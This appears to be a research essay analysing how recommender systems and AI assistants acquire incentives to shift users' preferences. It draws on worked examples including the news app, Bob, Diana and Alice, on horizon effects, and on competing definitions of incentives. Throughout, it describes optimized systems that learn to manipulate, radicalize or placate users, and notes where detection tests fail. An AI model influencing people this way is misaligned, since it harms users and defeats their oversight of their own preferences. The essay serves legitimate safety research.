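The myopic and long-horizon policies used the same learning algorithm and differed only in the discount factor (0 for the myopic policy, 0.99 for the long-horizon one). Both pushed users' tastes toward around 270 degrees, the long-horizon policy much more strongly. Under a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way, toward 80 degrees.

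Carroll and colleagues then valued the items that users picked by three standards: the user's taste at the time, her initial taste, and the taste she would have had by then with a random feed all along. The table gives the totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The recommenders in the table learned directly from the simulated users, and the evaluation used the true rules for how tastes change.

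| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| by random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy gets the most engagement, but its value of −0.08 means that, judged by their initial preferences, users got nothing on balance from the items they ended up choosing. The policy does even worse when judged by the preferences users would have had under a random feed, probably because the region around 270 degrees is 140 degrees from where users started but 170 degrees from the 80-degree position where a random feed would have tended to take them.

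The myopic policy falls between the long-horizon policy and the penalized long-horizon policy in every row. It shifts people's preferences less than the long-horizon policy does because it never gives up immediate engagement in order to shift them. But the most engaging mix of items sometimes shifts preferences too, and the myopic policy's objective doesn't penalize that.

The penalized policies maximize the equally weighted sum of the first three rows, so their high scores on that sum are partly by construction. Comparing the two unpenalized policies is more informative, because neither learned from the second or third measure. The penalized long-horizon policy's engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower, is about 30 percent below the unpenalized long-horizon policy's but only about 8 percent below the myopic policy's.

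The penalized myopic policy pursues the same sum but considers only one step at a time, which Carroll and colleagues say leads to somewhat arbitrary behavior. It reaches 12.90 instead of 16.05. A system that can look ahead can avoid a preference shift as well as cause one, which partly explains the objection in the 2021 abstract to "artificially stifling" recommenders by making them myopic.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation. They also say they can't guarantee that the results would hold for real users, whose preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change. The simulated users also have to pick something at every step, so a user who dislikes the feed can't ignore it.

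A real operator would also have to estimate users' tastes, because it can't observe them directly. Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past choices to estimate how tastes would develop under a new recommender. In their tests, the model valued the unpenalized long-horizon policy's items at 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. It estimated that policy's sum at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and the penalized long-horizon policy's at 14.87 instead of 16.05. It still ranked the two policies correctly, but it overestimated the one it was meant to flag. The test conditions were also favorable, because half the training data came from a recommender that offered the evenly spread mix 80 percent of the time. A commercial platform may have little data of that kind.

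### What to measure a shift against

The second and third rows of the table depend on a baseline. Carroll and colleagues call a baseline a *safe shift*, meaning a way for preferences to develop that they are willing to trust. If the preferences of a recommender's users develop very differently, the operator should investigate. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that every such difference is harmful. They expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so their method will penalize some safe recommenders.

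The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call very crude. It treats every change as a potential problem, including changes people are glad of. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a man called Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that is rewarded in training according to the preferences he had when he started. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

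Measuring shift from the same baseline can miss harm. If a man is already a conspiracy theorist when the measurements begin, a feed that keeps him one causes no shift, while a feed that helps him stop being one does. Measuring his preferences again later doesn't necessarily help, since he may ask for more of the same. An earlier recommender may even have made him a conspiracy theorist. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by trying to infer from a user's recorded choices what she preferred before she used the recommender.

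This problem had already appeared in research on side effects, which tries to stop AI agents from doing unnecessary damage while they pursue a goal. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes agents that were penalized for any difference between their environment's current and starting states. The penalty encouraged them to restore the starting state, even when the environment would naturally have changed. In environments with random elements, it also produced large negative rewards soon after the start, which overwhelmed the reward for the task. A feed penalized in this way would have a similar problem with a person whose interests change often, because the penalty would grow whatever the feed showed.

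The table contains a hint of the same tendency. Under the penalized long-horizon policy, the chosen items scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones.

The other baseline that Carroll and colleagues use is a random feed. They would like to know how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and absorb all content. Nobody can observe such a person, so they substitute a user who sees a random selection, and they call the changes in her preferences *natural preference shifts*. A random feed at least doesn't favor any particular content.

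But the baseline still depends on which stories are available. Suppose half the stories in the news app are sensational. Over ten visits, a random feed shows about five of them to the reader who starts at 0.55, raising $s$ to about 0.80. The per-episode feed raises it to 1, which is 0.20 above the baseline. If nine stories in ten are sensational, the random feed raises $s$ to about 0.98, and the shift under the per-episode feed looks almost natural even though that feed behaves exactly as before. An operator could therefore improve its score by filling the app with sensational stories. The 2022 simulation avoids this problem because its items are spread evenly around the circle.

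The opposite mistake is also possible. The per-episode feed leaves the reader at 0.45, where she started, while a random feed drawn from the evenly split app would take her to about 0.70. An operator who compares only the two values of $s$ would put the per-episode feed 0.25 away from "natural", even though it didn't change her. The measure that Carroll and colleagues use avoids this error here because it values only the stories she was shown, and dry news is worth 0.50 to her whatever $s$ is. But it can still penalize a feed that changes people for the better. If a feed introduces someone to a subject she comes to love and would never have found in a random selection, the measure gives little value to the items she now enjoys, because it is based on the preferences she would have had with a random feed.

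One could instead ask how the person would have changed with no system at all. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence this way, by comparison with a policy that always does nothing, and acknowledge that such a policy is hard to specify in practice. For the news app, doing nothing might mean a blank screen, but a reader who finds a blank screen will open something else. If she would have opened a rival app that also took her to $s = 1$, then by this standard neither the per-episode feed nor the rival has made a difference to her. The standard also poorly suits tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change.

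A poorly chosen baseline can also create new incentives. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that some side-effect penalties give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that others are making. They trace part of the problem to the baseline, and one of their remedies is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of comparing the present with the distant past. This comparison would remove the news app's reason to undo the effect of a friend's recommendation.

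Carroll and colleagues use both initial and random-feed preferences as baselines, and call this "hedging our bets". Using both helps when the two baselines make different mistakes, but it doesn't help the person who discovered a subject she loves, because her new interest scores badly by both.

### Who has to judge

Farquhar and colleagues would say that this confirms their objection. They list an early version of Carroll and colleagues' work among the methods that try to avoid changing part of the world, whether as an aim or as a side effect. To set a penalty, a designer has to choose a baseline, a way of measuring distance from it and a weight, and together these choices amount to a view about which preferences people should have. To remove the incentive, she only has to decide, for example, that a system shouldn't earn reward by changing people's political beliefs, and people with opposite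 beliefs could agree on that.

A second objection is that the penalized long-horizon policy gets more reward when users' picks also suit their old tastes, so it can gain by keeping people as they were, as the ten-visit news app can when movements of $s$ are penalized. Carroll and colleagues admit this problem for a system that optimized only for initial preferences. The other two terms in their objective weaken this incentive but don't remove it.

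They answer the first objection by saying that they don't need to know which preferences are good. They only need to name some changes they trust and treat large departures from them with caution. This requires a weaker judgment than ranking all possible preferences, and they think an imperfect penalty is better than none. The answer is convincing if the penalty is used to prompt someone to check what a feed is doing. It is less convincing when the penalty goes straight into training, because the system then acts on every error in the baseline before anyone has checked.

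Removing the incentive can still require choosing a baseline, because with a path-specific objective, the designer has to specify how preferences would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or a fixed value. In their simulated news feed, all three reduced drift by similar amounts, though the trusted policy, a random feed, did slightly better. They also say that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is ethically complicated.

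The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues puts the two approaches in the same category because both evaluate what a system does by the preferences people would have had under some default. They use the default differently, however. Farquhar and colleagues recommend updating the default at each decision to start from the user's present state, which gives the system no reward for restoring an earlier state. Ordinary per-episode optimization needs no baseline, but this is because it leaves $c$ at zero.

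The 2024 paper also expresses more doubt that any formula could make the judgment for the designer. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this now, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he will want more. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want the trainer to keep nudging her. In both examples, the paper assigns the intervention a value of −100 for the person as they are now and 100 for the person they become. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

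Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as with no intervention. In both examples, the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from helping Diana start exercising. A designer who wants the trainer to help her has to decide that Diana is a better judge after she has exercised than before.

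## The view that a short horizon creates harms of its own

Even if a designer decides that Diana is the better judge once she has exercised, a trainer optimized one step at a time won't nudge her, because the nudge scores −100 now and the benefit comes later. The news app has the opposite problem, because its misleading headline brings extra clicks now but loses the reader's trust later. People who favor longer horizons argue that the short horizon causes the harm in both cases.

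The headline example best supports this view, because the headline is bad for the operator as well as the reader. Better predictions wouldn't help, since the system already predicts today's click correctly. Its objective omits the clicks it loses afterwards, so it can't avoid losing them. A slightly longer horizon solves the problem. The headline gains 0.10 clicks on the current visit and loses 0.05 on each later visit in the horizon, so a system whose horizon includes at least three later visits chooses dry news.

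### YouTube's move to longer horizons

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2019) says that most practical recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored how recommendations affect users' behavior in the long term. It presents reinforcement learning as a way to optimize for long-term engagement instead.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), citing a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The hypothesis was that clickbait raises engagement immediately but probably lowers it in the long run. They say that YouTube tested this successfully but give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

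Chen had already helped build a recommender that used reinforcement learning, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018). YouTube ran it in production to choose among millions of videos. It learned from logs of videos that other recommenders had picked, so its training had to correct for that selection. The paper reports simulations and live experiments on YouTube. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result at work inside an already sophisticated product, but adds that the learned policy did not run the whole recommender.

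*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, 2024) describes a system that combines predictions of users' short-term behavior to choose sets of items for long-term satisfaction. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares a recommender trained on the reward from a whole session with models trained by supervised learning. The session-level recommender did best on every estimate of long-term value, though a simpler model that favored individual positive actions achieved part of the gain. These estimates came from recorded data and a model of user feedback, not from a live test. The reward also covers only one session, so it would not fall if a user lost trust in the app and opened it less often the next month.

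### A decision process in which the user changes

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended it to cover people whose preferences change, and called the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

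The extension adds a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers anything about a person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action can score well with a person today and badly next month. In the news app, $\theta$ is $s$, which is also the score of a sensational story.

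Someone then has to choose whose evaluation counts. Systems trained on engagement make this choice by default, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. If nothing outside the user changes, a feed that maximizes total clicks over a horizon of $H$ steps maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the user's cognitive state when the system takes it. Carroll and colleagues call this sum *real-time reward*. With $H = 1$, it is the objective of a per-episode system whose episodes last one step.

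### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's example shows what happens as the horizon $H$ grows. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them once he believed in them. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. If the system does nothing for a step, he goes back to his original self. Carroll and colleagues treat his example as mathematically identical to Diana's, in which doing nothing scores 10 before she changes and −100 afterward. With those values, the two policies worth comparing earn the following totals.

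| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Expose him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

At horizons of one or two steps, the best policy leaves Bob alone. At horizons of three or more, it exposes him every time. The system can change him in a single step at any horizon, but the first exposure earns 110 points less than doing nothing. Each later one earns 90 points more than Bob would have given if left alone, so the system needs two later steps to make up the loss.

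Diana's trainer starts to nudge her at the same horizon because her numbers are the same as Bob's. No single horizon both protects Bob and helps Diana, so those who want a longer horizon for her sake need some other way to protect him.

The short horizon doesn't reliably protect Bob, either. If a friend turns him into a conspiracy theorist, the system with a horizon of one scores 100 for showing him more conspiracy content and −100 for stopping, so it continues, even though stopping for one step would reverse the change. A longer horizon doesn't help him here, since 100 points per step is also the best the system can do over ten steps.

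### Clickbait and the end of the episode

In the clickbait example, the system can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one gives clickbait to any user who still trusts it. Carroll and colleagues summarize this as always choosing clickbait, although in their tables of optimal policies the system switches to news once the user is disillusioned. A system that plans further ahead chooses news from the start.

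The effect of a longer horizon depends on how the operator lengthens it. The operator can make the episode longer, so that the system adds up reward over a fixed number of steps and then stops. Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy then shows a trusting user news at every step except the last, when it shows clickbait because there is no later reward to lose. The operator can also have the system plan again at every step, looking a fixed number of steps ahead each time. With any horizon longer than one step, this system never shows clickbait.

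The misleading headline in the news app follows the same pattern. In a ten-visit episode, showing it instead of dry news gains 0.10 expected clicks on the tenth visit, 0.05 on the ninth, and nothing on the eighth, counting the effect on later visits. The best policy shows dry news for the first eight visits and the headline on the last two, which yields 5.15 expected clicks, compared with 5.00 for dry news throughout. An operator who replaced one-visit episodes with ten-visit ones would still mislead the reader at the end of each episode. A system that always counted clicks over ten visits starting from the current one would never show the headline.

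### Three effects of the horizon

Earlier papers disagreed about horizons. Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives to influence people. Farquhar, Everitt and their colleagues gave examples of such incentives with a single-step horizon, and Chen suggested removing some of them by lengthening the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by distinguishing three effects.

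The horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If changing someone's mind takes five steps, a system trained over three steps can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works. This limit also rules out influence that people want, such as teaching a difficult concept.

The horizon also affects which kinds of influence are worthwhile for the system. Changing a user often takes time that the system could have spent pleasing her, so it needs enough later steps to make up the loss, as with Bob.

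Finally, the horizon determines which long-term costs count in the objective. Clickbait scores well unless the objective includes the later period when the user has stopped trusting the feed. In this case a longer horizon reduces harmful influence, whereas the other two effects favor a shorter one.

All three can apply to the same kind of influence, and then a longer horizon doesn't consistently encourage or discourage it. Carroll and colleagues work through a case in which the system earns 1 point per step if it doesn't influence the user. Influencing her takes more than one step and scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by one each step after that.

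| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | no influence |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | no influence |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | no influence |

An operator who tried horizons of 5 and 16 would see no influence at either and might assume that every horizon in between was safe. Carroll and colleagues construct a process in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They call it contrived, and expect that for most real kinds of influence, whether influence is optimal changes only a few times as the horizon grows.

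### When a long enough horizon always favors influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about very long horizons. It concerns processes with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, in which the user has only two possible cognitive states. She starts in one and moves to the other only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and she can never move back.

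Let $\bar{r}_{\text{after}}$ be the reward per step that some policy earns once she has changed, averaged over an unlimited future. Let $\bar{r}_{\text{never}}$ be the highest such average that any policy can earn without ever changing her. If

$$\bar{r}_{\text{after}} - \bar{r}_{\text{never}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive number $\epsilon$, then at every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximize real-time reward change her. The proof works because reaching the right situation and taking the action costs a fixed amount of reward over a limited number of steps. The advantage of having changed her keeps growing with the horizon, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost.

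These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's example fails them because he can go back, yet long horizons favor influencing him anyway.

The theorem does not cover the news app either, since $s$ can take many values, but the same reasoning applies. The ten-visit system did not change the reader at $s = 0.20$. She clicks less on sensational news than on dry news for the first six visits, equally on the seventh and more after that. The two plans therefore get the same total clicks over 13 visits, and the sensational plan gets more over 14. With a horizon of 22 visits, the system changes every reader, including one who starts at $s = 0$ and at first never clicks on sensational news.

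The theorem also applies to welcome changes. For example, a tutor's pupil who gets more from each lesson once she understands the basics could satisfy its conditions. But an operator who lengthens the horizon to avoid clickbait has no guarantee that the longer horizon will favor welcome changes.

### Costs that never lower the reward

A longer horizon makes the system avoid the misleading headline because distrust eventually lowers clicks. But however long the horizon, it gives the system no incentive to avoid harms that don't lower the reward.

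Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, even if that means refusing her later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging healthy habits, so it helps her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied. Her earlier self might have been horrified, but no longer provides ratings. Illness would affect the objective only if it made her less satisfied with the assistant while her ratings still counted.

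Platforms' measures of long-term satisfaction can have the same gap. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video recommender whose reward is a weighted sum of the time a user spends playing a video, how much of it she plays, and whether she likes, shares or comments on it. The engineers set the weights by studying how each kind of feedback relates to the time users later spend in the app. This would make the recommender avoid videos that drive people away, but a user whose judgment got worse while she happily spent more time in the app would still count as a success.

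Another example in the 2024 paper is harder for supporters of long horizons to accept, because the system makes a person worse off by both her original standards and her later ones. In her original state, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in either state, but she scores both options 20 points higher after the change, and inaction returns her to her original state.

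A system with a horizon of one leaves her alone and earns 50 over ten steps. The best ten-step policy influences her nine times, stops on the last step, and earns 185. But that policy is worse for her than being left alone, whether judged by her original preferences (5 compared with 50) or her influenced ones (205 compared with 250). The system chooses it under the longer horizon because making her easier to please raises its total.

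A change in her scores might mean that she is more satisfied, or only that she uses the scale differently, and adding up the scores can't show which. The argument that she is happier after the change, and that the system was right to bring it about, assumes that a 20 from the influenced person represents more satisfaction than a 5 from the original one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can safely assume this.

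### Trading one harm for another

Lengthening the horizon also restores the incentive that per-episode optimization was supposed to remove. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical recommender that can use clickbait at a horizon of one but needs a longer horizon to discover how to encourage addiction. An operator who lengthens the horizon to remove clickbait may get addiction instead, and shortening it again brings the clickbait back. They say it is still an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

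In the news app, four visits is the shortest horizon at which the system clearly does better by showing dry news than by showing the misleading headline. It is also the shortest at which the system clearly does better by showing sensational news to the reader who starts at 0.45, which changes her preferences. The two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers in the example. If each misleading headline lowered later click probabilities by 0.15 instead of 0.05, a horizon of two visits would be enough to prevent it, and the reader at 0.45 would still be safe. The readers at 0.55 would drift to $s = 1$ whether the horizon was two visits or four. A real operator might find a similar gap between the thresholds for two particular harms, but would have to know both thresholds to use it.

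An operator who knows that misleading headlines destroy trust can penalize them directly and doesn't need a longer horizon. A longer horizon is more useful for harms nobody has thought of, because the system can learn to avoid any that eventually reduce its reward. But the system can also learn to change users in ways nobody has thought of, if doing so increases its reward.

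## Where a side effect ends and an incentive begins

Krueger and colleagues wrote that a myopic learner has no incentive to cause distributional shift. Carroll and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that myopic systems "can still have influence incentives". Both statements can be true of the same news app because "incentive" has several published definitions, which give different results for the reader who starts at $s = 0.55$.

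The per-episode app has no instrumental control incentive on her taste, because the rise in $s$ brings it no reward. Everitt and colleagues deliberately left side effects out of their definition, but two later definitions include them.

### Impact incentives

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an *impact incentive*, which covers anything that optimal behavior predictably changes, whether or not the change brings in reward. To apply it, someone has to choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

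$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the chance factors. Here $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value $W$ takes under policy $\pi$ when chance turns out as $\varepsilon$. Roughly, a system can't do its job as well as possible without moving $W$ away from where the baseline would have left it.

For the news app, let $W$ be the reader's taste on her next visit and let the baseline be dry news. If her taste starts at $s = 0.55$, every optimal per-episode policy shows her a sensational story, which raises $s$ to 0.60, whereas dry news would leave it at 0.55. The app therefore has an impact incentive on her taste at any threshold below 0.05. Carey describes a case of this kind, in which a user would have clicked on persuasive videos even before they changed her preferences.

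A causal influence diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to some utility:

$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to W \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{decision} \to \dots \to \text{utility}.$$

An impact incentive on $W$ requires a path from the decision to $W$ and a path from the decision to utility, but the two can be completely separate. In the per-episode diagram, one arrow runs from today's story to tomorrow's taste and another from today's story to today's click, which is enough for an impact incentive. Without a path to utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, so optimality would not require a change in $W$. An instrumental control incentive requires a single path from the decision to utility that runs through $W$, so any diagram that admits one also admits an impact incentive.

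This makes the diagram much less useful for ruling out an impact incentive in a recommender. Any feed whose stories affect both clicks and tastes fails the test, and we can tell whether the incentive exists only from the actual numbers.

Whether a shift in taste counts as an impact also depends on the threshold and the baseline. With a threshold of 0.10, no single visit counts as an impact on the next visit's taste, although nine visits move the reader by 0.45. Looking at her final taste instead doesn't solve the problem, because Carey extends his definitions to a sequence of decisions by examining each one while holding the policy for the others fixed. If the app replaced any one of ten sensational stories with a dry one, the other nine would still take her from 0.55 to 1. None of the ten decisions affects her final taste when judged alone, so only comparing whole policies reveals the shift.

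Suppose an operator uses a random feed as the baseline. The per-episode app shows dry news to the reader whose taste is at 0.45 and leaves her taste unchanged, but a random feed would sometimes have raised it to 0.50. The app then has an impact incentive on her taste even though the app did not change it.

### Incentives for reward influence

Carroll and colleagues' comparison with a system that does nothing leads to another broad definition. They call the probability distribution of a person's cognitive states, $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$, under inaction the *natural reward evolution*. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if

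$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. Any difference counts, however small, and it doesn't have to help the system.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate how broad their definition of an incentive is with an objective that rewards a system only for acting unpredictably. The best policy picks actions at random, and its effect on people plays no part in its selection. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, the objective still creates an incentive for reward influence under this definition, because optimizing it successfully changes those preferences. Their definition concerns what optimization will do in the world, whereas the instrumental definition concerns which effects help a system get reward.

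They chose the broader definition to be cautious, citing the built-in drift that continued in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated feed after the incentive was gone.

The two definitions can also give different answers for systems with long horizons. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to dislike the life. An assistant that scores everything by Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although his later self would rate each step at −10. The change in his preferences doesn't raise the assistant's score, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them. But every optimal policy changes them, so it does have an incentive for reward influence.

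Applying this definition to the news app requires choosing what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it by default, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If showing dry news counts as inaction in the news app, inaction leaves $s$ at its starting value. The table gives the verdicts for the reader's taste, with a threshold below 0.05 and dry news as the baseline for the impact incentive too.

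| Is there an incentive? | Per-episode app, $s = 0.55$ | Ten-visit app, $s = 0.55$ | Per-episode app, $s = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | no | yes | no |
| Impact incentive | yes | yes | no |
| Incentive for reward influence | yes | yes | no |

For the reader at 0.55, the claim that a myopic recommender has no incentive to shift preferences is therefore true under the instrumental definition and false under the two broader ones. Even under the broader definitions, not every myopic system has this incentive, since the per-episode app has none for the reader at 0.45.

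The two broader definitions don't always agree either. Suppose that without a feed, half of a group would come to love football and half tennis, and that with the feed, each person comes to love the other sport instead. The distribution of tastes is the same as it would have been without the feed, so there is no incentive for reward influence. Carey's definition is based on how each person's taste differs from what it would otherwise have been, so the swap counts as a change.

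That comparison is difficult in practice because nobody can observe the same person under two policies. Carey points out that an operator can instead compare distributions, which experiments can measure, for example by giving different feeds to randomly chosen groups. However, such an experiment would not detect the swap.

### The mutual-information objection

A system without an instrumental control incentive has no reason to look for ways of changing people, but it may still influence their preferences systematically. This can happen when preferences have *mutual information* with reward, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with identifying this problem with focusing on instrumental control incentives.

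Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximize what they spend. The game sells a longsword and a flashier sword that costs more but is no better in a fight. A new player knows this, but if she loses to a stronger player with the flashy sword, she concludes that the sword won the match and buys one. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword 20. The game then earns 15 more if the software chooses the opponent with the flashy sword.

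A designer can try to remove this incentive by scoring each match as though the player still ranked the swords as she did before it. She also learns from either match that swords beat the wooden spoon she started with, and the calculation still includes this knowledge. Given her old ranking, the software predicts that she will buy the longsword for 5 after either match, so it no longer has an incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

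This works because both matches teach her the same thing. Suppose instead that a match against the flashy sword also teaches her its special moves, and that knowing them makes her want that sword even if she thinks the swords are equally good. Her knowledge and her ranking then change together. The designer has reset only the ranking, so the software still predicts a sale for 20 and chooses the same opponent as before. The player comes away overvaluing the flashy sword, as if the software had aimed for that.

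The news app can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that of the 0.05 by which each sensational story raises the reader's click probability, only 0.02 comes from a change in taste. The other 0.03 comes from her getting to know the people in the stories. A designer gives the ten-visit app a path-specific objective that ignores changes in taste but overlooks familiarity. For the reader at 0.45, the app now credits ten sensational stories with

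$$10 \times 0.45 + 0.03 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 9) = 5.85$$

clicks, compared with 5.00 for dry news. It makes the same choices as an app with no safeguard, and her taste changes just as much. Familiarity would only have to account for a little over a fifth of the effect for this to happen.

Removing the path helps in some cases. Suppose a site suggests five posts, one at a time, and a user leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.50 and on her first post about pandas with probability 0.40. Once she has read about pandas, she clicks on every further panda post. Five panda posts bring 2.00 expected clicks, and five cat posts bring only 0.97. A system that ignores the change in her opinion estimates 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows her cats. But if she clicked on her first panda post with probability 0.60, the same system would estimate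 1.38 clicks for the panda posts, show them, and change her opinion. And if every available post changed people's opinions, no method of choosing among them would prevent the change.

Incentive researchers accept the objection and clarify their claim. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) used the term "control incentive". A year later, Everitt and colleagues changed it to "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that the concept covers control only as a means of getting utility. The concept describes a system's subgoals and doesn't guarantee that the system will leave everything else unharmed.

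The rejoinder is that "side effect" is too mild a term. A system can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the player's ranking, which is the behavior that changing its objective was meant to prevent. The reply successfully defends the definition, but it doesn't justify treating the absence of an instrumental control incentive as evidence that people are safe.

A designer could also reset the player's knowledge, or the reader's familiarity with the people in the stories. With both channels removed, the news app scores ten sensational stories at 4.50 clicks and shows dry news. But designers may not know all the channels, and removing each one makes the system worse at its job. After enough removals, the game company might do as well by choosing opponents at random.

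Per-episode optimization is less exposed to this problem than a path-specific objective, because it removes every path through later visits, including ones nobody thought of. The per-episode app shows dry news to the reader at 0.45, regardless of how the 0.05 divides between taste and familiarity. But per-episode optimization can't remove an association between what gets a click today and what changes the reader for tomorrow.

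### Interesting content that radicalizes

The hard case for Farquhar and colleagues' approach is a user who is radicalized by the content she finds most interesting. A per-episode feed shows her that content because it interests her. The feed would make the same choice even if her politics could not change, so it has no incentive to change them that the approach could remove.

Farquhar and colleagues' approach is safe only if the user's politics are stable, in the way that a puzzle box is stable if it stays shut when someone fumbles with it. But if the content that interests her also tends to radicalize her, a feed that selects for interest will push her politics in a consistent direction rather than at random.

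A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose posts vary in how interesting they are to the user and in how strongly they radicalize her, that both qualities follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. A feed that picks the most interesting of $n$ posts picks one whose radicalizing effect is, on average,

$$\rho\, m_n$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected interest of the best of $n$ posts in the same units. With 10 posts, $m_n$ is about 1.54, and with 1,000 it is about 3.24. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the larger selection roughly doubles the average radicalizing effect, from 0.77 to 1.62 standard deviations, although the feed never takes radicalization into account. If $\rho$ is zero, a larger selection makes no difference. If $\rho$ is negative, it protects her.

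The claim that training doesn't search for by-products therefore fails when $\rho$ is positive. Searching for interesting posts is then partly a search for radicalizing ones, and a better search finds more of them. Still, a feed rewarded for radicalizing people would also pick dull posts if they radicalized well enough, which the per-episode feed would never do.

### When behavior cannot reveal the incentive

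For the reader at 0.55, the per-episode app and the ten-visit app show the same stories, so their logs are identical. The per-episode app chooses each story for today's clicks. The ten-visit app chooses it both for those clicks and for what it gains from the change in her taste. Either reason alone would be enough, so the shift in her taste is overdetermined.

One pattern that Carroll and colleagues list is influence that is optimal at every horizon. In that case, shortening the horizon doesn't change what the system does, so comparing systems with different horizons gives no evidence about why they act as they do.

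Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering also fails here if every reader starts at 0.55. The test involves retraining the recommender in a world where preferences stay fixed. The ten-visit app would still show sensational news in that world, so the test would detect no tampering.

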